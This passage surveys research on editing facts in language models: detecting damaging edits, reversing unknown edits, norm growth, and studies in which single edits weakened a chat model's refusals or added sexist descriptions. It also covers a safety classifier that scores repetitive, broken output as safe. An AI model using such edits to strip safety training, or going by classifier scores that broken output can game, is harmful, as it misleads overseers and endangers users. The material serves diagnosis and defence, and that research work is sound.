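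Nobody has published a standard cutoff, and borrowing one from a paper would be risky because normal sizes are likely to differ between models and layers. The group's two papers also scale the norm differently. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* divides it by the number of neurons in the layer, while *Rebuilding ROME* divides it by the number of entries in the matrix. It is safer to make a few hundred edits to fresh copies of the model and measure the typical norm. Disabling edits were about 400 times larger than ordinary ones on average, so a cutoff of 20 or 50 times the typical norm should separate most of them. That cutoff is an inference from the averages and would need to be checked against the spread of individual edits.

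The norm of one update can't reveal slow damage, because every edit in a long sequence may be ordinary in size. The distance between the current matrix and the original measures the accumulated change. This distance is also useful for MEMIT, but it has to be checked in every layer that MEMIT edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, spikes in these distances coincided with MEMIT's breakdown on GPT-J.

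ROME's denominator, (C⁻¹k)ᵀu, gives an even earlier warning. It depends only on the two keys, so the program can compute it before searching for a new value, a search that took 20 optimisation steps per edit in Caddeo and colleagues' settings. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the hard facts and 9.60 for ordinary ones. Its absolute value matters because the released code can also produce a negative denominator.

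### Perplexity

Measures of the weights can show that an edit is abnormal, but someone has to run the model to find out whether it still works. Yang and colleagues proposed perplexity for this purpose, because running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to each token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

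Here N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigned to token xᵢ given the tokens before it. The average inside the brackets is the quantity that language models are trained to minimise, so perplexity should rise when an edit undoes the effects of training.

The group collected 10,000 English sentences from common training sources such as Wikipedia and BookCorpus, and made smaller sets of 50 and 1,000 sentences for quicker checks. To test whether perplexity tracks general ability, they damaged three models with various editing methods, making 23 versions of each. For each model, 20 versions had perplexities between the original value and 1,000, and the other three had values near 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000. As perplexity rose, scores fell on every task they tested, including common-sense questions, exam questions and reading comprehension. The number of sentences made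 little difference to this relationship.

A check with 50 sentences is quick because the model only has to process them, not generate text. Yang's 43-day search covered roughly 380,000 edits, or around ten seconds each, including the time to make the edit.

The perplexity cutoff of 1,000 works for finding collapsed models but is far too high for finding damaged ones. After Yang's group made 107 ordinary edits to Llama 2 7B with MEMIT, its perplexity rose only from 37 to about 100, but its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google, fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. A rule that compares a model's perplexity with its original value would have caught this. Caddeo and colleagues used such a rule to flag any model whose perplexity had risen by more than half, although they kept 1,000 as their definition of collapse.

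Their results suggest that an even lower cutoff would cause few false alarms for ROME. In 95% of single edits, perplexity rose by less than 0.05%, while collapsed models had perplexity at least several times the original model's. A cutoff of 1% or 10% would fall between these two ranges. It is unclear how many edits also fall there, so anyone using such a cutoff should expect to review some borderline cases.

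Perplexity also depends on the chosen text. The standard sentences are in English, and an edit might leave a model's English intact while damaging its ability to use another language or write code. Users who need those abilities could add samples of that language or code to the check, though the published correlations might not hold for them.

### What the usual scores miss

Even a very high success score doesn't rule out a flash. In Gupta's 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 99.7 percentage points with the original code and 97.8 with the corrected r-ROME. Hu's group also point out that an edit can score well even if it severely overfits the model to one fact.

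Two measures of text quality can mislead about a single model, just as locality can. Consistency measures how similar the model's text about the subject is to reference texts, and fluency measures how varied its two-word and three-word sequences are. Yang and colleagues compared the Motion edit, which ruined GPT-2 XL, with the Vanderbilt edit, which did it no general harm:

| Measure | Motion, from Apple to Microsoft | Vanderbilt University, from Nashville to Toronto |
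|---|---|---|
| Locality (higher is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Consistency (higher is better) | 69.08 | 43.65 |
| Fluency (higher is better) | 612.29 | 642.65 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 6,274.74 | 68.38 |
| PIQA (guessing gives 0.5) | 0.546 | 0.708 |

The broken model scores higher than the healthy one on consistency, as it does on locality. The healthy model scores about 5% higher on fluency, but that difference would be easy to overlook. Only perplexity makes the damage obvious, and the broken model's near-random answers to the physics questions in PIQA confirm it. The comparison covers only two hand-picked edits, so it can't show how often these scores are misleading.

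### Repetition in generated text

Many broken models repeat one word endlessly, so Gupta and colleagues tried to detect this automatically. They had each edited model write ten texts, counted how often each token appeared, and calculated the entropy of those counts. Entropy is zero if the model only repeats a single word, and it rises as the model spreads its output over more words. They then scaled the entropy by the size of the model's vocabulary.

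Low entropy is good evidence that a model has collapsed, but a collapsed model can also have normal entropy. A model that writes random words has high entropy, possibly higher than that of sensible text. The fluency score in the Motion example, which is also a kind of entropy, was nearly normal although the model had collapsed. Generating ten texts also takes longer than reading 50 sentences of similar length, because the model has to produce the tokens one at a time. The texts are more useful if a person reads them, since word salad is obvious to a reader even when its statistics look normal.

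### Tests of general ability

Benchmarks measure the loss of ability that users would notice, but they take the longest to run. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, the models couldn't do the four language tasks without worked examples, so each of the 800 test prompts had to include several. To save time, the researchers tested only about once every ten edits. When a model failed suddenly, any edit since the last test could have caused it, so they had to look at the weights to find the one responsible.

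These tests can detect damage that develops without a spike in perplexity. GPT-2 XL, when edited with MEMIT, lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before it broke down. It is hard to predict which abilities a model will lose first, so a small set of tests can miss a loss. Running a broad set of tests at intervals and checking perplexity after every edit would cover both gradual and sudden damage with a reasonable amount of computation.

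### Finding and reversing someone else's edit

The checks so far are for someone who made the edit themselves. Someone who downloads a model may not know that anyone has edited it. If the publisher offers an official copy, the simplest check is to compare its weights with those of the downloaded model. Hu's group recommend getting models from authoritative sources in the first place.

Detecting an edit is much harder without an official copy of the model to compare against. *Position* (2025), a paper on the safety risks of editing language models, reviews classifiers that try to tell edited facts from unedited ones. These classifiers need a set of known edits for training and a list of suspect facts to check. They also do poorly on edits from some methods, such as MALMEN, which uses a separate network to generate the weight changes. Their performance is especially poor when the facts to check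 differ from those in training.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* describes a method, EditScope, that works from the edited matrix and needs no list of suspect facts. It retrains one layer of the model to identify, from an edited matrix, the new answer that the edit was meant to produce. After training on 600 matrices that the researchers had edited themselves, it identified the right answer for 99% of new ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and 91% of those to Qwen 2.5 7B, a newer model from Alibaba. Accuracy was slightly lower for types of fact absent from training, at 87% for Qwen. EditScope recovers only the new answer, so someone who finds that an unknown edit promotes "Valencia" still has to work out which subject it concerns.

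The reversal method uses singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces ordered from largest to smallest. A ROME update is a rank-one matrix, so it may show up among the largest pieces. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the update, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, where the edit was spread over several pieces. Removing the largest pieces should therefore remove the edit, and this requires neither the original weights nor knowledge of the edited fact.

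The table shows results for 310 ROME edits, using roughly the best number of pieces for each model. KL divergence measures how far the edited model's output probabilities are from the original model's, and is zero when they match.

| Model | Pieces removed | Original output restored | Edited answer remains | KL before reversal | KL after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
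| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.62 |

Removing the new answer is easier than recovering the old one. Many of the outputs that didn't match were still close in meaning, such as "footballer" for "soccer player". Llama 3 did as well on six language tasks after the reversal as it had after the edit, so the reversal caused no visible further harm. But the comparison was with the edited model, so it doesn't show that the reversal fully restored the original model's abilities.

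The same decomposition can help show that a matrix has been edited. The researchers removed between zero and 15 pieces from a matrix and counted how many different continuations the model gave for each of 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages. GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage when the matrix had been edited, compared with 1.37 when it had not. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 (1.84 against 1.36). These averages don't show how reliably the method would classify a single matrix.

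These methods are designed to detect any edit, whether or not it damages the model, and most edits leave the model usable. The results are also weak evidence about flashes, because a sample of 310 CounterFact facts would contain only about one that breaks GPT-2 XL. A flash should be unusually easy to find this way, since an update hundreds of times larger than normal ought to make up most of the largest piece. Removing that piece might then undo most of the damage, but no one seems to have tried this on a collapsed model.

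Removing the largest pieces can also erase edits that the owner wants to keep. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, try to reverse only chosen edits by finding the parts of these pieces that each edit depends on. They report that this preserves the other edited facts, and suggest that edits remain separable if there aren't too many. This could help an owner who discovers one bad edit after making many good ones.

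### A checking procedure

Someone who edits a model with ROME can run most of these checks in order, starting with those that need the least compute. Researchers have tested several of the signals separately, but apparently nobody has tested the whole sequence, so its order and most of its cutoffs are inferences.

1. Save the matrix that ROME will change. In GPT-2 XL, this is about 10 million numbers, or less than 1% of the model.

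2. Compute the denominator and check the subject's position before looking for a new value. Yang's measurements support the denominator as a signal, but using it to block an edit is an inference, and there is no published cutoff. A single-token subject at the start of the prompt is a weaker warning, since many edits that fit this pattern don't cause a collapse. If either check raises an alarm, switch to the corrected code.

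3. Compute the norm of the update before adding it to the matrix, and compare it with the norms of ordinary edits to the same layer. Gupta's group tested this signal, but the user has to choose the cutoff.

4. After the edit, measure perplexity on 50 sentences and divide it by the original model's perplexity on the same sentences. Yang's group tested perplexity with a cutoff of 1,000. A much lower cutoff based on the ratio is an inference from the small changes that Caddeo and colleagues found after ordinary edits. If the result is borderline, repeat the measurement with 1,000 sentences.

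5. Have the model continue a few unrelated prompts and read the results. Then test the new fact both on the bare prompt and with other text in front of it, because edits made with the corrected code can fail on one and succeed on the other. Combining these two tests is an inference from the separate experiments on broken text and on corrected code.

6. In a long sequence of edits, also track the distance from the original matrix and run a set of language tests at regular intervals. Gupta's group did both, but the best interval is unknown.

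7. If the model fails a check, put the saved matrix back instead of making a rollback edit. The collapses that remained after rollback in Caddeo's experiments support this advice. Restoring the matrix that ROME changed undoes its edit exactly, whatever the edit did to it.

Removing a stored update, as *OneEdit* does, is less safe than restoring a saved matrix. It should work well for updates of ordinary size, but after a flash, rounding can prevent it from recovering the original weights. Many programs store weights in half precision, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring numbers around 100 are 0.0625 apart. If an edit adds 100 to a weight of 0.0123, the computer rounds the result to 100, and subtracting 100 afterwards gives 0, so the original weight can be recovered only from a saved copy.

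## Damage that remains after the repair, and newer editing methods

Removing the flash facts or correcting ROME's code gets rid of toxicity flashes, but neither stops the slower damage that Hu's group call toxicity buildup. In Hu's long run without the flash facts, the norm of the edited matrix grew by a smaller amount and more smoothly, but it kept growing. Gupta and colleagues report that with the corrected code, r-ROME, the weight changes also keep growing and performance on language tasks falls as edits accumulate. They call this an inherent limitation of ROME.

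The loss is easier to see in the model's probabilities than in its scores. For facts unrelated to an edit, Gupta's group measured how much more probability the model gave the right answer than the false one. After separate r-ROME edits to GPT-J, the average gap was 26 percentage points. After 5,000 edits in sequence, it was 0.16 points, although the right answer still had the higher probability in about 60% of cases.

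### MEMIT's late breakdown

MEMIT's failures are better evidence about the damage that remains, because the fault in ROME's code can't explain them. For *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta's group used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J one at a time. Locality fell from the start, and the model slowly lost earlier edits, though only about a third as many as with ROME. After about 1,400 edits, the model suddenly broke down. This resembles a toxicity flash, but the edit at which it happened did no such damage to a fresh model, so no single edit caused the breakdown.

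Other experiments found damage much sooner. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *"Why" Has the Least Side Effect on Model Editing*, used MEMIT to update Llama 2 7B with answers to questions about the news. After five edits, the model's average accuracy on three sets of science questions had dropped to around 50%. For most kinds of question, accuracy later dropped again, though this second drop was delayed when MEMIT wrote several facts at once. Edits that answered "why" questions never caused the second drop, perhaps because their answers are whole sentences, like the text that models learn from.

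*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested more editors on Llama 2 7B and found that most preserved the model's general abilities for fewer than 20 edits. PMET, an editor of the same family as MEMIT, preserved them for hundreds of edits. With ROME, larger models lost these abilities more slowly than small ones. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

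These studies used different models, facts and tests, which probably explains much of the spread between five edits and 1,400. Anyone who wants to know how many edits are safe has to measure it on their own model.

### How ordinary edits add up

Gupta's group attribute the damage to the edited layer drifting from its original weights. A model's layers learn together, and each depends on the output of earlier layers, so they argue that repeatedly editing only one layer eventually makes it incompatible with the others. As evidence, they show that the distance from the original weights rises slowly while the model forgets slowly, and jumps when the model fails. This is consistent with their explanation, but distance and forgetting both increase with the number of edits, so it doesn't prove that the distance causes the damage.

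*Knowledge in Superposition* attributes the damage to overlap between stored facts. For example, an edit to "Spain" also slightly shifts the layer's output for "France". Suppose 1,000 edits each shift France by 1% of a full edit. The shifts add up to about 32% of a full edit if their directions are unrelated, or ten full edits if they all point the same way. This explanation is compatible with drift, since overlap is about how one edit affects other facts, while drift is the combined effect of all the edits on the layer.

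*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) adds a reason for the growth to speed up. The analysis uses ROME's published update and leaves out C for simplicity. An edit then replaces the layer's old output Wk with the new value v and leaves its response to every perpendicular key alone. It follows that the squared norm changes by

‖Ŵ‖² − ‖W‖² = (‖v‖² − ‖Wk‖²) / ‖k‖²

The matrix's norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the output it replaces. With a key of length 1, replacing an output of length 10 with a value of length 11 adds 121 − 100 = 21 to the squared norm. A matrix with a larger norm also tends to produce longer outputs, so if each new value is again 10% longer than the output it replaces, the growth compounds. The paper therefore predicts exponential growth, and its measured norms fit that prediction.

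Editors other than ROME also cause this growth. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that the norms of the edited matrices in Llama 3 8B rose with every edit, over as many as 10,000 edits. MEMIT increased these norms to more than ten times their original values, and AlphaEdit, a newer editor, doubled them. The layers on either side did not change. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports the same steady rise for every editor it covers, and also for ordinary training confined to a few layers.

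### Which facts interfere with each other

Interference is hard to study in a real model because nobody has a full list of the facts it has learned. So in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) made up two small sets of facts, each with 200 entities and 50 relations. Links between entities are spread evenly in one set, while in the other a few entities have many links, as in real life. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with 6, 12 or 24 layers on three-token sentences (subject, relation, object) until the models reproduced about 99% of the facts, then edited the models with ROME.

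Facts about other subjects that shared the edited relation survived at least 99% of the time, but other facts about the edited subject survived only 17% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

This is unsurprising given how ROME works. A GPT model processes "Spain" at the start of a prompt without access to the words that follow, so the key is the same whether the prompt asks about the capital or the continent, and both prompts get the new value. ROME tries to limit this by penalizing changes to the model's predictions after "Spain is a", but that covers only one continuation.

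In the uneven world, editing well-connected subjects did the most damage. The correlation between a subject's number of links and the overall loss of accuracy was 0.82 to 0.94, compared with about 0.3 in the even world. Part of this correlation is expected, because if an edit mainly harms facts about its own subject, a subject with more facts has more that can be damaged. Edits that moved the subject's internal vector further also tended to do more harm, except in the 24-layer model of the uneven world.

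Takahashi and colleagues then compared the facts that changed with facts about the same subject that didn't. The changed facts had relations more similar to the edited one, so editing Spain's capital should be more likely to change the model's answer about Spain's largest city than about its currency. The answers for the changed facts also tended to sit in more crowded regions of the model's internal space, but the difference was sometimes tiny and was reversed in one of the six models.

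A third difference is that the changed facts scored higher on "distortion", which is how far an edit moves the model's output for a fact relative to how far it moves the subject's vector. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model's answer is more likely to change when its output moves further, so distortion partly measures the change itself.

### RECT: dropping the small changes

An early remedy trims each update before adding it to the model. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured how much ROME's edits changed individual weights in GPT-2 XL, using facts from ZsRE. After one edit, 20% of the weights in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7% of their original value, and after 15 edits, 73% had. They concluded that edits change the weights too much and overfit the model to the new facts.

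Their method, RECT, divides each entry of the update by the weight it will change. It keeps the entries with the largest relative change and sets the rest to zero. For example, adding 0.6 to a weight of 6 changes it by 10%, while adding 0.02 to a weight of 2 changes it by 1%, so RECT is more likely to keep the first entry. They recommend keeping the top 40% of entries.

With that setting, RECT kept over 94% of the edits' success and paraphrase scores and improved locality. Keeping a random 40% of the entries worked less well, and keeping only the top 20% lost too much of the new fact. The edited models also did better on most ordinary tasks, such as summarising text and answering questions, but sentiment analysis remained a problem. Gu and colleagues stopped these comparisons at 20 edits and left longer runs to later work.

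RECT would be poor protection against a flash. If all the entries of an update were the same size, keeping 40% of them would still leave about 63% of its norm, so an update 400 times too large would still be about 250 times too large.

### AlphaEdit: writing where old facts have no weight

AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) restricts the direction of an update. For example, suppose keys have two components, and the second is zero for every fact worth preserving, as in (1, 0) or (3, 0). Changing the second column of the matrix then doesn't affect those facts, because their keys multiply it by zero. An editor storing a new fact with the key (0.8, 0.6) can use just the (0, 0.6) part and leave the old facts unchanged.

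The set of such harmless changes is called the null space of the old keys. AlphaEdit finds and uses it as follows:

1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia as a sample of what the model knows.
2. Find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. In practice no direction is completely empty, so the program accepts those whose eigenvalue, a measure of how much the keys use a direction, is below 0.01.
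3. Build a projection matrix P, which removes everything else from an update. The program does this once and reuses P for every edit.
4. Solve for an update within those directions that stores the new facts, disturbs earlier edits as little as possible, and stays small.

Fang's group edited each model with 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100. The comparison included RECT and PRUNE, another editor that restrains weight changes during sequential editing. As in the r-ROME tests, guessing would score about 50% on the success measure.

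| Editor | Llama 3 8B, success | Llama 3 8B, locality | GPT-J, success | GPT-J, locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 89.5 | 16.2 | 83.1 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 98.6 | 63.6 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 49.8 | 86.2 | 53.9 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 61.4 | 98.8 | 72.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 99.8 | 75.5 |

On Llama 3, all the older editors scored not far above guessing. AlphaEdit kept nearly all the new facts, and after 3,000 edits the model still did as well as the original on six language tasks. With the other editors, those scores fell close to zero after 2,000 edits. Fang's group also added the projection to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, which improved their editing scores by 28% on average.

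Fang and colleagues prove that their projection leaves preserved knowledge unchanged, yet the locality column shows a drop of almost 22 points on Llama 3. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and it holds only to the extent that those keys have no component in the directions AlphaEdit uses. The locality questions involve subjects closely related to the edited ones, and their keys may well have components in those directions.

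### How long AlphaEdit lasts

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reran the released code and got nearly the same success, paraphrase and locality scores at 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows the success scores on CounterFact.

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
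| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

By 5,000 edits, every model had fallen to the level of guessing. The paper suggests that the null space may fill up, since every new fact has to fit into the same limited set of directions. General abilities declined more gradually. Llama 3 8B's F1 score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end.

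GPT-J's recovery is hard to believe. Another 5,000 edits should not restore a model that has lost nearly everything, and its scores on language tasks never showed a matching collapse. Suresh and Hariharan say that the recovery could be an artefact of the evaluation. If so, the low scores at 5,000 edits may also be an artefact.

The method's success also depends on the model's design. Its success rate was 99.8% on Qwen 2.5 3B after 2,000 edits, but stayed below 50% on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, a normalisation step after the MLP rescales the layer's output, which may break the method's assumption that a change in the matrix passes straight through to the rest of the model.

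In the reproduction, the edited models wrote incoherent text even though their success scores matched the published ones. Suresh and Hariharan traced some of the incoherence to a fault in the program that generates text. After they replaced that program, the unedited models wrote normally, but the edited ones still didn't. They could not determine whether the remaining incoherence came from another fault in the code or from the editing itself. If the editing caused it, AlphaEdit's high scores hide the same kind of damage that ROME's once did.

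### Limits on the growth

Liu and colleagues compare how fast the norm can grow under different kinds of editor, assuming that the keys and the requested changes in output never exceed a fixed length.

An editor that ignores its earlier edits can make each update as large as the first, so the limit on the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. Editors such as AlphaEdit take earlier keys into account. Liu's group show that the largest possible update then shrinks with each edit, to a half, a third, a quarter of the first, and so on. After 10,000 edits, the limit on the total is about 9.8 times the first update, compared with 10,000 times for an editor that ignores earlier edits. A third approach computes all the edits so far as one batch from the original weights. By the same reasoning, its total change stays below a fixed limit however many edits there are.

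Trimming each update afterwards, as RECT does, lowers the norm but leaves these growth rates the same. That fits RECT's results at 2,000 edits, which were better than MEMIT's on locality but still poor on Llama 3.

The limits hold only while the requested changes stay bounded. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* suggests that they may not, because a growing matrix produces longer outputs, which lead the editor to compute longer target values. So an editor with a good theoretical limit can still fail over a long series of edits. Computing all the edits as one batch avoids the problem but requires storing the original weights and the full list of edits. Pan's finding that larger batches delay the second drop is consistent with this.

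Two newer editors control the norm directly. ENCORE (2025) limits its growth with regularisation, a penalty that discourages large changes. MOSE (2026), which borrows WilKE's rule for choosing layers, keeps the norm constant, though that alone doesn't guarantee that the facts stored in the model are intact.

### Whether one edit can still break a current model

ROME's original code can still break GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with a single edit, but both models date from 2021 or earlier. In Yang's tests, Llama 3 8B collapsed only when its start marker was missing.

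AlphaEdit's equation suggests that it shouldn't produce this kind of flash on any model. For a single fact edited into a fresh model, the published solution simplifies to

r(Pk)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²)

Here r is the change in output that the edit requires, and Pk is the part of the key that survives the projection. The norm of this update is ‖r‖ multiplied by ‖Pk‖ / (1 + ‖Pk‖²), and that fraction is never more than one half. As with MEMIT, a tiny key gives a tiny update. Earlier edits only add to the denominator, so the limit also holds later in a sequence, and the norm could spike only if r suddenly jumped.

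This derivation is inferred from the published equation, and the released code may differ, as it did for ROME. There is little direct evidence. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* describes the norm's growth in Llama 3 8B under MEMIT and AlphaEdit as continuous, which counts against large spikes. But Fang's group edited in batches of 100, as did Suresh and Hariharan, who measured abilities only once every 1,000 edits. One harmful fact could easily go unnoticed in such a run. The newest models in the reproduction also date from 2024, and none has more than eight billion weights.

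None of these studies repeats the 2024 search by Yang's group, which edited one fact at a time, each in a fresh copy of the model. They therefore do not test whether a single edit with a current editor can still ruin a current open model. At the pace of Yang's search, about ten seconds per edit, trying all 21,919 CounterFact facts on one model with one editor would take about two and a half days on a single processor, and longer for a larger model.

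## Whether factual edits make models write offensive or unsafe text

The damage described so far is a loss of ability, but some people who edit models worry that a model will stay fluent and start insulting people or answering requests it should refuse. Several groups have tested this, and the results depend on what the edit is about. A single edit that adds accurate information on a sensitive topic can weaken a chat model's refusals. Changing a person's recorded gender or citizenship can introduce prejudice into the model's descriptions of that person. The evidence that edits to neutral facts cause such problems is weaker, and any effect is hard to separate from the general loss of ability.

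### Two uses of "toxicity"

Hu and colleagues use "toxicity" to mean leftover changes in a model's weights. None of their five scores measures offensive language, and the published outputs of collapsed models are repetitive or meaningless.

The confusion arises because researchers in the same field also edit models to make them less toxic in the everyday sense. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, built the SafeEdit benchmark for this purpose. It contains 540 harmful questions in nine categories, which they combined with 48 prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. Their "toxicity" covers help with crimes, such as selling stolen art, as well as insults and slurs.

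The two literatures also use similar terms for a model's internals. DINM, an editing program from Wang's group, looks for a "toxic layer", the layer where the model's internal states differ most between a safe and an unsafe reply, and changes the second MLP matrix there. WilKE also changes the second MLP matrix in its chosen layer. But Wang's group call weights toxic if they help produce harmful replies, whereas Hu's group are describing weights that an edit has disturbed.

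### Edits about sensitive topics

*Sowing the Wind, Reaping the Whirlwind* (Hazra, Layek and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that one edit can make a model less safe. The researchers used ROME to make a single edit that added accurate but sensitive information to Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests. They then asked the model other harmful questions and compared the share of unsafe answers before and after the edit.

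They used several sets of questions, including their own NicheHazardQA, which covers six sensitive topics, and the existing HarmfulQA, which groups harmful questions under ten broad subjects such as history and business. The table gives the average across topics.

| Question set | Questions about | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| NicheHazardQA | the edited topic | 28% | 59% |
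| NicheHazardQA | other topics | 31% | 34% |
| HarmfulQA | the edited topic | 22% | 25% |
| HarmfulQA | other topics | 22% | 22% |

Unsafe answers roughly doubled on the edited topic in NicheHazardQA but barely changed on other topics. The weaker effect in HarmfulQA may be due to its broad subjects, since two questions about history can have little in common. In a third set of 191 questions without topic labels, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.7% to 7.9%, or from about seven questions to 15.

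The edited model's sample replies are fluent and answer the question, so the model has lost refusals rather than collapsed. The size of the effect is uncertain because each topic in NicheHazardQA had only one edit and roughly 40 to 80 test questions. Another edit on the same topic might have given a very different figure. The edited content was also sensitive, so these results don't show whether an edit about Spain's capital would weaken refusals.

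*Safety Arithmetic* (2024) describes a way to make a model safer without retraining it, and applies the method to edited models as well as to ordinary chat models and models fine-tuned for particular tasks. This shows that other researchers also consider edited models a safety concern, but it isn't independent evidence of how much harm an edit does.

### Edits to facts about people

Halevy, Sotnikova and colleagues (2024), in *Flex Tape Can't Fix That*, looked for bias after edits to biographical facts. They assembled 3,516 edits to people's gender, citizenship, birthplace, native language or field of work. They edited GPT-J with MEMIT, MEND and constrained fine-tuning, and then used MEMIT on Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and the chat versions of both.

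In one of their tests, three people compared 252 pairs of descriptions. GPT-J wrote one description in each pair before a MEMIT edit and the other afterwards, and both described the person whose record the edit had changed. The table shows the average ratings for five of the seven flaws the raters looked for. A positive number means more of the flaw after the edit, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

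| Edited fact | Pairs | Sexism | Xenophobia | Racism | Classism | Unprompted religious content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74 | 0.509* | −0.009 | −0.014 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| Citizenship | 91 | 0.004 | 0.172* | 0.059* | 0.051* | 0.081* |
| Field of work | 87 | 0.027 | −0.008 | 0.004 | −0.004 | 0.023 |

The rise in sexism after gender edits is by far the largest change. Most of these edits changed a man to a woman, and the model often then described the person as an animal or an object. After one edit, it called the physicist Arthur Schawlow "a female cat". Halevy's group point out that transgender women would need this kind of correction, so the problem could affect real users.

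The smaller changes are less certain because testing for seven flaws after three kinds of edit takes 21 significance tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant by chance even if editing had no effect. The raters found no significant change after edits to a person's field of work, which suggests that the harm depends on what the edit is about.

These descriptions can be offensive, but they are about the edited person and respond to a prompt about the edited fact. They don't show that changing Schawlow's gender makes the model insult anyone else. They also come from GPT-J, which has had no safety training.

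Halevy and colleagues tested all five models for a different kind of bias, in which an edit changes the model's answers about a person's other characteristics. GPT-J picked the right field of work for 24% of people before the gender edits, 7% after MEMIT edits and 2% after MEND edits. The drop was 33 percentage points in the chat version of Mistral but only six in the chat version of Llama 2. Chat training therefore gives no reliable protection, although a model that starts with fewer right answers has less room to drop.

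Editing a fact about one person sometimes affected facts about other people, and some groups were affected more than others. MEMIT did the most damage in the chat version of Mistral, where confidence in the right answer fell for about ten of the 30 combinations of racial group and type of fact. Black, East Asian and Jewish people were among the most affected across the models. A model that loses facts about some groups faster than others is biased, but a check for offensive language would not detect this bias.

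### Many edits to neutral facts

Most factual edits have nothing to do with crime, gender or nationality. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li and colleagues made long sequences of neutral edits and then gave the models two safety tests. In ToxiGen, the model judges whether a statement about a minority group is hateful. In TruthfulQA, it chooses between true answers and common misconceptions. They concluded that even dozens of edits can compromise the safety of a model, including one trained to follow instructions.

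These results are weak evidence about harmful text, because both tests score the model's choices, not text it writes. A model that can no longer recognise a hateful statement won't necessarily produce one. Most of the editors had already damaged Llama 2 7B's general abilities by that point, so the lower safety scores may just reflect that decline.

Some safety scores rose again after 100 edits, which Li's group attribute to severe disruption of the model's knowledge. Random guessing could explain such a rise. A model that guesses scores about 50% on a test with two possible answers per question, so if the original model scored 45%, damage that reduced it to guessing would raise its score.

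A more direct experiment would make one neutral edit to a fresh copy of a safety-trained model, check that the model still writes coherently, and compare its refusals with the original's. None of these three studies did this. Editing most neutral facts seems unlikely to change refusals much, because an ordinary ROME edit barely changes the model's perplexity on everyday sentences. But perplexity on those sentences doesn't measure refusals, so a large change is still possible.

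### Why a classifier can miss a broken model

Researchers often measure harmful text with a classifier, a program that labels each reply as safe or unsafe, or rates how offensive it is. A classifier may miss a toxicity flash, despite the name, because a model that repeats one word endlessly rarely says anything offensive. The classifier may even rate such a model as safer than the original.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, found this problem in edits meant to reduce harmful text. They used DINM to edit six models with 50 harmful requests from SafeEdit. By the classifier's measure, almost all the unsafe replies disappeared. But Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Ministral 8B produced almost nothing but repetition after editing. In the paper's example, the model just writes "Car" again and again. They call this "pseudo-detoxification".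 Only Qwen2 7B gave safe replies without noticeable repetition.

They also varied the strength of the edits, using five learning rates and one to 15 training steps. Stronger edits generally led to fewer unsafe replies but more repetition. Someone who chose the settings by the classifier's score alone could therefore end up with a broken model.

The results from Dong's group show that a classifier can label broken text as safe, whatever broke the model. They don't show how often a factual edit breaks a model, because the group didn't study toxicity flashes and DINM, unlike ROME, trains a matrix over several steps to produce a whole safe reply.

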